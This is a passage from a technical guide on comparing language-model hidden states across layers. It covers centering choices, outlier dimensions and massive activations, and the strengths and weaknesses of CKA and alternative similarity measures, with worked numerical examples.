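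Whitening also brings back the full linear invariance that Kornblith and colleagues argued against. For any invertible A, whitening X and whitening XA give the same result up to a rotation, so any later score that is unaffected by rotations is also unaffected by A. When there are fewer sentences than coordinates, whitening within the directions that the sentences span places every pair of sentences at the same distance. Whitening can suit questions about linear readouts when there are many more inputs than coordinates, but it does not suit claims about the shape of a trajectory.

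### One mean per layer or one for all layers

All these corrections involve a mean, and there are two ways to compute it. One can average the inputs' states at each layer separately, or average over all inputs and all layers together. The separate means, m(0), m(1), …, m(L), form a path of their own, the average path, and each state is the sum of a point on that path and a deviation:

h(l) = m(l) + r(l)

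Subtracting each layer's own mean removes the average path and leaves only the deviation r(l), so the result can't show whether all inputs follow a common path. Subtracting a single global mean shifts all the trajectories by the same amount and preserves their shape.

For example, suppose one input has the states (0, 1), (10, 1) and (20, 1) at three successive layers, and another has (0, −1), (10, −1) and (20, −1). Both move 20 units to the right. This is what happens to the first input:

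| Mean subtracted | Its states | Path length | Cosine of first and last states |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1), (10, 1), (20, 1) | 20 | 0.05 |
| One per layer | (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| One for all layers | (−10, 1), (0, 1), (10, 1) | 20 | −0.98 |

Subtracting the global mean from every hidden state does not change step lengths or the angles between successive steps, because the mean cancels when one state is subtracted from another. It does change the cosines between states. It places the origin near the middle of the path, which makes the ends of any long path point in opposite directions. Because hidden states often grow with depth, the later layers also have more influence on the global mean.

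Published comparisons appear to differ in whether they subtract the mean state first. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, plotted the cosine between neighboring layers against relative depth for models of several sizes, and found higher values in larger models. They first subtracted each layer's mean over the dataset, because the states grow longer with depth. Growth in length alone cannot change a cosine, so the subtraction controls for the shared direction instead. Their result therefore describes each token's state relative to those of other tokens. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* appears to measure the angle between consecutive states without centering, which can give a very different result. If a token's state goes from (30, 1, 0) to (30, 0, 1), the cosine is 0.999. If both layers have the mean (30, 0, 0),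 the cosine after per-layer centering is 0.

Pandey and colleagues report average curvatures of 0.71 to 0.83 radians for reasoning and analogy prompts and 0.27 to 0.31 for prompts that differ only in surface form. If these are angles between successive steps, subtracting a global mean from the hidden states leaves them unchanged. If each layer's own mean were subtracted, the angles would measure how a prompt's path bends relative to the average prompt's path, and the gap between the two groups could widen or vanish.

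Principal components raise the same issue, because removing a different set at each layer makes the steps between layers incomparable. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* uses one set of directions for all layers. It computes them from states centered and rescaled separately at each layer, then projects the raw states onto them, which preserves the average path. However, the shared directions do not fit all layers equally well. Sixteen directions kept 82.7% of the pooled variance, but only 12% of the variance at layer 0.

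The choice of mean should therefore follow from the claim.

| Claim about two networks | What to subtract |
|---|---|
| They arrange the inputs alike at matching depths | Each layer's mean (CKA already does this) |
| Inputs keep their places relative to one another through depth | Each layer's mean |
| Tokens travel similar distances, or turn at similar depths | Nothing, or one global mean |
| All inputs follow a common path | Nothing, or one global mean |
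| Neighboring layers hold similar states | Report the result with and without each layer's mean |

For claims about movement, one can also calculate the fraction of movement that all inputs share. At each layer, this is the squared length of the average step divided by the average squared length of the individual steps. The first section's toy networks A and B have the same step-length profile but different shared fractions. Network A adds 3, 3 and 3 for its three inputs, so its shared fraction is 100%. Network B adds 3, 3 and −3, so its average step is 1 and its shared fraction is 1/9, or 11%.

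## Handling coordinates with extreme values

When hidden states share a common direction or form a stretched cloud, the cause is often a few coordinates with extreme values. In the last layer of XLNet, a 2019 language model, one coordinate averages 180 across tokens, while the other 767 average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. A coordinate this large can almost entirely determine a similarity score. How to correct for it depends on whether the coordinate is extreme at most tokens or only a few.

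### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose mean or variance across many tokens is far larger than that of the other coordinates. A massive activation is an extreme value in particular coordinates at a few tokens. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) counts an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median.

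A coordinate that is large at every token can have the same mean as one that is extremely large at a single token. Suppose one coordinate is 30 at all of 100 tokens, and another is 3,000 at one token and 0 at the other 99. Both have a mean of 30, but their medians are 30 and 0, and their standard deviations are 0 and 298. Yang and colleagues identify "massive activations" by ranking coordinates by mean absolute value over all layers and tokens of 64 texts of 512 tokens each. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the largest averaged 7,567, which is 47 times the median coordinate. If one token per text were responsible, its absolute value would have to average about 3.9 million. The coordinate is therefore probably large at many tokens, in which case dropping the first token would not remove its influence.

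Extreme values also depend on where the hidden state is recorded. In LLaMA-7B, Raman and colleagues found massive activations in the running vector. In the normalized copy that enters the attention part, they found coordinates that are large across many tokens, which they attribute to the normalization and its learned gains. A trajectory of normalized copies may therefore contain outlier dimensions that the running vectors lack.

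### Where they appear and fade

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tracks the three largest coordinates through Llama and Qwen models. One or two feed-forward parts near the start add the extreme values. These persist because each later layer adds to the running vector rather than replacing it, and most layers add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in those coordinates. Near the end, one or more layers cancel the extreme values by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. The paper numbers attention and feed-forward parts separately, and the table converts those numbers to whole layers.

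| Model | Layers | Values appear in layer | Relative depth | Values fade in layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 0.06 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4–5 | 0.14–0.18 | 27–28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5 | 0.10 | 45–48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7 | 0.19 | 35–36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 7 | 0.18 | 40 |

An affected token's hidden state moves far away and later returns. In Qwen2.5-7B, Raman and colleagues found a value of −9,057 in coordinate 458 of the first token in an early layer, and +9,178 in the same coordinate near the end. A large last step for such a token can therefore be real, unlike the false jump that the final normalization produces.

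The pattern also depends on the architecture. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examined models that combine full attention with linear attention, which takes less compute. When full-attention layers were widely spaced, an isolated spike appeared just before each one. As these layers became more frequent, the spikes merged into a plateau.

Outlier dimensions tend to build up more gradually. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) counted the coordinates that ever had a value beyond ±6 in a 200-million-parameter model. The number grew with depth, and a typical layer had 20–60 such coordinates out of 1,280. The count includes coordinates that are extreme at only one token, so it may not be limited to outlier dimensions.

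### How a few coordinates dominate a score

Much of the current practice goes back to Timkey and van Schijndel's *All Bark and No Bite* (2021). They ran 85,000 tokens of English Wikipedia through GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates, and compared 500,000 random pairs of tokens. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Averaging each coordinate's term in the cosine over the pairs gives that coordinate's contribution to the average cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel then deleted the coordinates with the largest contributions and computed r², the squared correlation between the pairs' cosines before and after the deletion.

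| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | r² after deleting one | r² after deleting three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | over 99% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Word2Vec (fixed word vectors) | 0.130 | 3% | 1.00 | 0.99 |

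In BERT's layer 11, deleting one of the 768 coordinates makes the similarity ranking of pairs almost unrelated to the original. GPT-2's largest coordinate accounts for 76% of the average cosine, but deleting it changes the ranking little, presumably because it is large and fairly constant and so raises all cosines together. Deleting two more coordinates changes the ranking a great deal. (Timkey and van Schijndel used Hugging Face's library, so their layer 12 states for GPT-2 probably include the final normalization.) In the earliest layers of the four models, no small group of coordinates had such a large effect on the ranking.

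Some of these coordinates were probably extreme at only a few tokens. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between the states of first tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens in other positions.

### Why differences between model families matter

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found large differences in extreme values among newer models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest absolute value was about 8,000, in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, values increased gradually and reached only 30–40 in the final layers. In models with large middle-layer values, including GPT-2 and Pythia, one or two principal components accounted for 50–90% of the variance in those layers, while in models without them it took hundreds of components at every depth.

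Part of this contrast may come from the choice of tokens. Li and Subramani recorded one target word at a time (nouns, verbs and adjectives), whereas Raman and colleagues, who included first tokens, found a value of about −300 in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama 3's tokenizer normally puts a start marker before the text, so the first token is never a target word. Qwen2.5 and GPT-2 have no such marker by default, so a noun that opens a sentence is the first token, and its extreme value enters the table. A few such rows can make one coordinate account for most of the variance. Suppose one row in 100 has a value of 8,000 in a coordinate where the others have 0, and the remaining 1,535 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 5. That coordinate then accounts for 94% of the variance.

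The choice of tokens can't fully explain the differences between models, because Raman and colleagues' values for first tokens still differ by a factor of 30 between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A large difference at the first token can hide agreement at all the others. Suppose that at some layer, the first token of each 128-token text moves 9,000 units in one model and 300 in another, while the other 127 tokens move 10 units in both. The average step length is then about 80 units in the first model and 12 in the second.

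Extreme values can also inflate the measured similarity between models that both have them. Yang and colleagues mapped the states of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B into a common space and found a cosine similarity of 0.88 between paired layers, which fell to 0.29 when they left out the extreme coordinates. Extreme values can inflate CKA in the same way.

### Remedies

The usual remedies affect the two kinds of extreme value differently. In the example below, 767 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1. The 768th is either an outlier dimension with a standard deviation of 30, or an ordinary coordinate that has a value of 3,000 at one token in 100. The table shows this coordinate's share of the total variance after each remedy.

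| Remedy | Outlier dimension | Massive activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 99% |
| Drop the extreme token | 54% | 0.13% |
| Clip all values to ±10 | 10% | 0.26% |
| Delete the coordinate | 0% | 0% |
| Standardize | 0.13% | 0.13% |

Dropping the first token is the simplest remedy for massive activations, but it misses some of them. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found extreme values at start tokens and at tokens with little meaning, such as periods. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found further tokens whose states have unusually large norms in Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. These large norms can start in a different layer from the first token's and last for a different number of layers. The paper finds tokens that behave like the first one by picking those whose states have a cosine similarity above 0.95 with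 the first token's state. If a token is extreme in either model, one should drop its row from both models' tables at every layer so that the rows still match. The token has to stay in the input, because otherwise the next token becomes the first.

Clipping replaces every value beyond a cap with the cap. Since each model's scale is arbitrary, a multiple of its median magnitude is a fairer cap than a fixed number. But clipping also erases movement beyond the cap. If the cap is 100, a change from 8,000 to 7,900 becomes 0. Conclusions about model size can depend on the cap, so trying several is worthwhile.

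Two 2026 studies delete whole coordinates, but by different rules. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's states for clean and corrupted text using CKA, after deleting the five coordinates with the highest variance on the clean text. Yang and colleagues delete the top 1% by mean absolute value, which is 20 coordinates in Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 25 in Qwen3-4B. Five coordinates are 0.65% of the width of GPT-2 Small but 0.33% of the width of Qwen2.5-1.5B, so deleting a fixed number removes a smaller share of a wider model. As with principal components, building a path requires deleting the same coordinates at every layer.

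Deleting only the largest coordinate is rarely enough, because massive activations occur in groups. Sun and colleagues explain why for Llama 2 7B. In the feed-forward parts that create them, the output in each affected coordinate k is approximately

λₖ (s · h̃)²

where h̃ is the normalized state, λₖ is a large constant, and s is a direction that is nearly the same for all affected coordinates. When a state lines up with s, all of these coordinates become extreme together, in nearly fixed ratios. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two largest values at the first token are −9,057 and −5,757, so deleting the first coordinate leaves another that can still dominate a score.

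Standardization keeps every coordinate but gives them all equal variance:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the coordinate's mean and standard deviation over all inputs. In the example, standardizing reduces the outlier dimension's share of the variance from 54% to 1/768. The massive activation's share also falls to 1/768, but nearly all of that variance still comes from one token, and the other tokens' ordinary variation in that coordinate shrinks by a factor of about 298. However large it was originally, a lone extreme value among n rows ends up about √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, which is 10 with 100 rows and 32 with 1,000. It is therefore better to drop extreme tokens before standardizing.

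Rank-based scores replace each value in a state with its rank among that state's coordinates, then correlate the ranks of two states. A value of 8,000 counts as only one rank above the next largest. In a state with 768 coordinates, a coordinate that ranks highest in both states adds at most 0.004 to the correlation. But ranks discard the distances between values, so they can't measure steps.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested several of these remedies by measuring how well similarities between words matched human ratings in four datasets. Standardization did best, improving on the raw states everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Ranks helped in every layer, though often less than standardization. Subtracting the mean did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the extreme coordinates vary widely. Removing the top seven principal components left the last layers of GPT-2 and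 RoBERTa with poor scores. These results suggest that standardization recovers information that the extreme coordinates obscure, but they don't show that it preserves the shape of a trajectory.

### What standardization costs

Standardization can give different results for two networks that compute the same function. Suppose a rotation that leaves every prediction unchanged spreads the example's dominant direction evenly over all 768 coordinates. Each coordinate then has a variance of 1 + 899/768 = 2.17. Standardizing divides every coordinate by the same number, so the dominant direction keeps its 54% of the variance, whereas standardizing in the original coordinates reduced its share to 0.13%.

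Standardization therefore works only when extreme directions line up with individual coordinates. Elhage and colleagues tested whether they do by measuring kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. Kurtosis is about 3 when a state's coordinates follow a normal distribution, but about 225 when one coordinate is 30 and the other 767 are drawn from a standard normal distribution. In their model, kurtosis was far above 3 before a random rotation of the states and almost exactly 3 after it. Rotating the model's weights to match the rotated states barely changed its loss.

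Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute the alignment to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update of each weight separately. When they trained a network with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers, it performed as well as the original, but the kurtosis of its residual stream was about 3. Whether standardization removes a dominant direction could therefore depend on a detail of training, so it makes sense to compute kurtosis for both networks before standardizing.

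Like whitening, standardization amplifies coordinates that barely vary, along with their rounding error. Large coordinates can have this problem too. Near 9,000, adjacent bfloat16 values are 64 apart, so if a coordinate stays in that range and varies by only 5, its stored values are either identical or 64 apart. If they differ, standardization would turn rounding error into the coordinate's entire signal. Setting a minimum standard deviation prevents the amplification of coordinates that barely vary, but avoiding the rounding problem in large coordinates can require recording them in 32-bit format.

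The most serious problem for trajectories comes from standardizing each layer separately, which puts each layer on a different scale. Suppose an input is 2 units above the mean in some coordinate, and the next layer adds nothing to it there. If that layer spreads the other inputs out so that the standard deviation rises from 1 to 2 while the mean stays the same, the input's standardized value falls from 2 to 1, so it appears to move even though the layer left it in place. Separate standardization also removes growth that all inputs share, as does any scale factor set separately for each layer.

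Using one mean and one standard deviation per coordinate for all layers avoids this, because the difference between layers is then the layer's update divided by a constant:

z(l+1) − z(l) = Δ(l) / σ

Dividing each coordinate by a standard deviation pooled over layers makes sense only if the coordinate plays a similar role throughout the network. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) makes this assumption when it averages hidden states over layers, on the grounds that each layer only adds to the running vector. Massive activations can also dominate the pooled value. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 300 in 24 of 28 layers and 1 in the other four, the pooled value is about 278, and dividing by it almost removes the variation in those four layers. Dividing coordinates by different constants also changes step lengths and turning angles, so the raw path is worth reporting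 alongside the standardized one.

### Whether extreme values belong in the comparison

Removing extreme values would be harmless if they had no effect on what a network does. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for such an effect by setting individual coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measuring how much the predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's influence on the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

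Raman and colleagues obtained very different results for massive activations in newer models. They set the extreme values in the feed-forward output to zero and measured perplexity, a measure of prediction error. This raised perplexity from 6.5 to about 72,000 in Qwen2.5-7B on one collection of texts, but only from 14.8 to 14.9 in GPT-2. Removing extreme values one step earlier, inside the feed-forward part, raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity only to 6.6. The two results are hard to reconcile because Raman and colleagues report that the earlier intervention also keeps massive activations out of the running vector. Their table also gives the same perplexity, 1,301,562.25, for two different models on different texts, which suggests a copying error.

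Other studies propose roles for massive activations. Suppose one coordinate of a state is 8,000 and the other 1,535 are about 5. RMSNorm, before any learned gains, turns these values into about 39.2 and 0.02, so the next block receives nearly the same vector whatever the token was. Sun and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as implicit parameters of the model. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise found that once they appear, the direction of the first token's state hardly depends on the input. An and colleagues argue that massive activations help the network scale attention output according to context.

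A trained network may rely on massive activations even though networks in general don't need them. Sun and colleagues suppressed them by changing the normalization, without making the model worse at predicting text. Two networks may therefore both have massive activations because they share a design, rather than because they process particular sentences in the same way.

Removing massive activations is reasonable for claims about how networks arrange their inputs, because these activations are nearly the same for every text. Claims about how all tokens move, including the first, should take them into account. Removing outlier dimensions is harder to justify because they can vary between inputs. When Yang and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3 model to imitate the larger one's hidden states, leaving out the top 1% of coordinates lowered its final score on a set of math problems from 11.3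 to 5.6. When they added an objective based on the larger model's predictions, leaving out those coordinates lowered the score from 55.6 to 45.3. The coordinates that inflated the similarity score therefore seem to have contained something useful for training, so results should be reported both with and without them, as with the top principal components.

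## Scoring the similarity of layers that differ in width

Layers of different width have no axes in common, but one can still compare how they arrange the same inputs. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the most common measure of this. Its main weakness is that a single direction with high variance can determine almost the entire score.

### Linear CKA from two tables of inner products

Let X be the n × d₁ matrix of one layer's hidden states and Y the n × d₂ matrix of the other's, each with its column means subtracted. Computing CKA takes three steps:

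1. Compute the inner product of every pair of inputs within each network. This gives two n × n tables, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ.
2. Multiply the tables entry by entry and add up the products to get ⟨K, L⟩.
3. Divide by the sizes of the tables, ‖K‖ and ‖L‖, where a table's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

The result is the cosine between two lists of n² numbers. The length of each list doesn't depend on the layer's width, because each inner product in step 1 sums over all coordinates to give one number, whether there are 768 or 1,536.

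Suppose network A has one coordinate and places three inputs at −1, 0 and 1. Network B has two coordinates and places the same inputs at (−1, 0.5), (0, −1) and (1, 0.5).

| Inputs | Inner product in A | Inner product in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with itself | 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 with itself | 0 | 1 |
| 3 with itself | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | −1 | −0.75 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | −0.5 |

Each pair of different inputs appears twice in the full table, so ⟨K, L⟩ = 1.25 + 1.25 + 2 × 0.75 = 4. The tables have sizes 2 and 2.5, so CKA is 4 / (2 × 2.5) = 0.8.

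Rotating a layer's states by R leaves K unchanged, because (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Multiplying all states by α multiplies K by α², which cancels in step 3, and centering removes any shift. But stretching a single coordinate changes the score. Doubling B's second coordinate lowers CKA from 0.8 to 0.32, even though B's first coordinate still matches A exactly.

Kornblith and colleagues show that ⟨K, L⟩ equals ‖YᵀX‖², the sum of the squared entries of a d₂ × d₁ matrix. With many inputs, computing it this way takes less computation. For 100,000 tokens, K has 10 billion entries, while YᵀX has about 1.2 million for GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

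### Why high-variance directions dominate

Kornblith and colleagues also rewrite CKA in terms of principal components:

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√(Σ λᵢ²) √(Σ μⱼ²))

Here λᵢ is the variance along the first network's i-th component, and uᵢ lists the inputs' positions along that component, scaled to unit length. μⱼ and vⱼ are the same quantities for the second network. The term ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² is 1 if the two components spread the inputs in the same pattern and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Each match is weighted by the product of the two variances, λᵢμⱼ. If a direction has 900 times the variance of another in both networks, a match along it counts 810,000 times as much.

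Suppose two networks each have one outlier coordinate with variance 900 and 767 coordinates with variance 1. The coordinates are uncorrelated within each network, and inputs far outnumber coordinates. The denominator is then 900² + 767 = 810,767.

| What the networks share | Numerator | CKA | CKA after deleting the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the outlier | 810,000 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Everything except the outlier | 767 | 0.001 | 1 |

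Standardizing the coordinates has nearly the same effect as deleting the outlier, giving 0.001 when only the outlier is shared and 0.999 when everything else is. (With fewer inputs, the plain formula gives even unrelated representations a score above 0, which debiased versions correct.)

Much smaller outliers matter too. When two networks agree in all 768 coordinates, a coordinate with a standard deviation of 5.3 accounts for half of the score, although it holds only 3.5% of the variance. An outlier can also make the score low when the networks agree completely. If both networks have the same 768 patterns, but only one amplifies the first pattern to a variance of 900, CKA is 0.07. This could easily happen between model families, since some have far larger outliers than others.

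### Reading a grid of similarity scores

Researchers usually compute CKA for every pair of layers and plot the scores as a grid. For GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-1.5B, counting each model's embedding layer, the grid has 13 × 29 = 377 cells. Corresponding layers should form a bright band from the first layers to the last. Researchers can also compare a network with itself, and every cell on the diagonal is then 1.

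Kornblith and colleagues tested whether such grids identify the right layers. They trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design from different starting points, then matched each layer to the most similar layer in every other network. With linear CKA, the match was the layer at the same position 99.3% of the time. The rate was 45.4% with linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% with variants of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older family of measures. The CCA rates were no better or only slightly better than guessing.

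This result is the main reason for CKA's popularity, but it doesn't carry over fully to transformers. In the same paper, all the measures identified layers better than chance in transformer encoders, and one version of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA. The test also requires knowing which layers correspond, and this is only obvious when both networks have the same number of layers.

Scores also rise with width. When Kornblith and colleagues widened their networks, CKA between separately trained copies approached 1, and early layers reached high scores at smaller widths than later layers did. If a researcher studying the effect of training data finds that two large models score higher than two small ones, the difference may therefore come from width.

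### Why neighboring layers score high

In a transformer, neighboring layers would look similar even if every layer added random noise. Suppose a layer adds an update that is uncorrelated with the current states, spreads over the same directions in the same proportions, and has r times their typical length. If C is the covariance matrix of the old states, the covariance between old and new states is also C, and the new states have covariance (1 + r²)C. Therefore

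CKA = ‖C‖² / (‖C‖ × (1 + r²)‖C‖) = 1 / (1 + r²)

If each update is one fifth as long as the original hidden state, CKA with the starting layer is 0.96 after one update and still 0.68 after 12. A grid of CKA between layers then has a bright diagonal that fades toward the corners, which is easy to mistake for gradual, orderly processing.

Depth alone can raise these scores. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* found that the size of each layer's update is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. If a 12-layer network has updates of relative length 0.2, a 28-layer network following the same path would have updates of about 0.086, and its neighboring layers would score 0.99 instead of 0.96. In a grid comparing the layers of two networks, small updates also widen the band of high scores, since a layer that matches layer 14 will match layers 13 and 15 almost as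 well.

CKA falls much further when an update concentrates its variance in one direction than when it spreads the variance across many. If a representation has equal variance in 768 directions, an update of relative length 0.2 along one of them lowers CKA to 0.66. A sharp boundary in a grid of CKA scores may therefore mark a layer that creates an outlier direction but hardly changes the rest of the representation.

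### Blocks produced by a few inputs

Similarity grids for large networks often contain a bright square, which represents a long run of layers that all appear nearly identical. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) found these squares in the grids of image classifiers that were very deep or very wide for the amount of training data. The squares also appeared for narrower networks trained on fewer images.

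Inside a block, the first principal component explained most of the variance and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. Removing that component almost eliminated the block. The layers still transformed their inputs nonlinearly, but classifiers trained on their states improved little from one layer to the next, and deleting some of the layers barely affected accuracy. High CKA between layers of one network can therefore indicate that some layers are redundant.

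The pattern reversed when layers were compared between networks. Layers outside the blocks were reasonably similar across different depths and widths, while layers inside them were highly dissimilar, even between networks of the same design trained from different starting points.

A small set of images explains both findings. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found that some images lay orders of magnitude further along the first component than the median image. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another network of the same design. Plain blue or white images produced even larger states. Removing the 10% of images furthest along the component eliminated the block in all three networks they examined, and removing 1% was enough in one network. Versions of CKA that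 measure the similarity of two inputs differently also showed blocks, though weaker ones.

Massive activations can have the same effect in a language model. In Qwen2.5-7B, they persist through most of the layers, so a grid whose rows mix first tokens with others should show a block across those layers. Between language models, the error can go in the opposite direction from the error between image classifiers. Suppose one of 100 rows in each network has a value of 3,000 in one coordinate, and all other values are unrelated between the networks and have a standard deviation of 1. If the extreme row is the same in both networks, CKA is above 0.999. If it is row 1 in one network and row 2 in the other, CKA is about 0.0001.

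First tokens have extreme hidden states in many language models, so the extreme rows will often be the same in both models and the score will be too high. To check for this, one can remove the inputs that lie furthest along the first component in either model and recompute the grid. If a block or a bright band disappears, it depended on those inputs.

### Changing CKA without changing what a network computes

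Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far such changes can lower the score. They take a layer's centered states, leave a fraction ρ of the inputs in place and move the rest a distance c in one direction. As c grows, CKA between the original and the altered states approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / (average of ‖x‖²) × √PR

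Here m is the mean of the states that stayed in place, x is the original states, and PR is their participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions. PR is the square of the summed variances along the principal components, divided by the sum of the squared variances.

Moving one input far enough from the other 999 can bring CKA close to 0. If that input's state has average length and PR is 100, the limit is 1/999 × 1 × 10 = 0.01, although the other 999 inputs keep exactly the same relative positions. Even moving one of 1,000 inputs by ten times the typical length of a state lowers CKA from 1 to about 0.7 if the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions. In Du and Ma's T5 measurements, the 99th-percentile token was 25 times as large as the median.

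The move has no effect on a following layer whose weights have no component in that direction. Davari and colleagues also show that when a flat boundary separates two groups of inputs, one group can move away without changing the boundary or the margin around it, so the same classifier still works. In separate experiments, they used optimization to raise or lower CKA values with little effect on the networks' behavior.

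The argument that later layers can ignore the move is weaker for transformers. Normalization shrinks the rest of the moved state before the next block receives it, but the sensitivity to extreme inputs remains.

CKA changes when the hidden states for half the inputs move far from the rest. A measure of arrangement should change in this case, because the arrangement has changed. But this sensitivity rules out using CKA to decide whether two networks compute the same thing.

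Some later work has sought measures less sensitive to such moves. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports one that stayed stable under shifts that keep groups separable, while CKA fell. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes measures based on the order of distances. Its experiments perturbed 2% of the points in two datasets, one of 1,000 random points and one of 10,000 image representations. CKA and mutual k-nearest-neighbor overlap both fell to near zero as the perturbation grew. Mutual k-nearest-neighbor overlap counts how many of an input's closest neighbors two representations share.

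The collapse in neighbor overlap is surprising if neighbors were chosen by smallest distance, because moving 2% of the points far away should then leave the overlap at about 0.96. The collapse would make sense if neighbors were chosen by largest inner product, since a very long vector can then become a neighbor of many other points. It is therefore worth stating how neighbors were chosen, and scaling states to unit length before using inner products.

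### What the alternatives ignore

**Canonical correlation analysis** finds a pair of weighted sums, one of each network's coordinates, that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A common score is the average squared correlation, which stays the same when any invertible linear map is applied to either network's coordinates. The score therefore counts a direction with tiny variance as much as the one with the largest variance, and it fails when there are too few inputs.

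SVCCA reduces this problem by first keeping only the components that together hold a chosen share of the variance. At a 98% threshold, it would keep 2 directions from Qwen3-8B and 3,477 from OPT-6.7B in the layers that Holmström and colleagues measured, so a score between them would describe very little of OPT. PWCCA instead gives more weight to correlations that account for more of a layer's activity. These measures sometimes agree with CKA. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that SVCCA and CKA both grouped recurrent networks by architecture.

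**Procrustes distance** rotates one set of states to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left:

d = min over rotations Q of ‖X − YQ‖

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* handles unequal widths by padding the narrower matrix with zeros or by reducing both matrices to the same number of principal components. Padding makes sense here because the search for the best rotation removes the arbitrary choice of axes. After centering, this distance ignores shifts and rotations but not overall size. Its angular version ignores size as well:

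cos θ = (sum of the singular values of XᵀY) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

Procrustes weights a shared direction in proportion to its variance, while CKA weights it in proportion to the variance squared. Partial whitening gives a range of measures between Procrustes and CCA. Measures that allow more flexible alignments need more inputs to give stable scores.

**Distance-matrix correlation**, which neuroscientists call representational similarity analysis, computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists. With rank correlation, the score depends only on the order of the distances. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found only a moderate correlation between results from this measure and from linear CKA, although both describe the overall arrangement of inputs.

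The two outlier cases show how much the choice can matter. The distance-matrix row gives the ordinary correlation of squared distances, assuming normally distributed coordinates.

| Score | Only the outlier shared | Everything except the outlier shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Distance-matrix correlation | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Procrustes (cos θ) | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| CCA (average squared correlation) | 0.001 | 0.999 |

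CKA and CCA give opposite results for the same pair of networks. Procrustes measures the proportion of variance the networks share, so it is a useful second score when outliers may be present.

Any score used to compute a path length must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which requires that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. 1 − cos θ violates this requirement when layers lie at 0°, 30° and 60°, because the two short steps are 0.13 each but the direct distance is 0.5. The angle itself satisfies it, since 30° + 30° = 60°. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* found that a 1 − cos θ measure violated the inequality in about 10% of sampled pairs in one large set of image networks. Rank correlation of distances also violated it in 14 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions.

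**Mutual k-nearest-neighbor overlap** finds each input's k nearest neighbors in both networks and averages the fraction shared. If k is 10, an input with four shared neighbors scores 0.4. The measure ignores how far apart distant groups are, so two clusters can move farther apart without affecting it. A hybrid called CKNNA, whose formula appears in *RL's Razor* (2025), computes CKA using only pairs that are neighbors in both networks. Replacing the inner product in CKA with a function that falls off quickly with distance also makes it focus on nearby inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found that the faster the function fell off, the less the results from this local version agreed with those from linear CKA.

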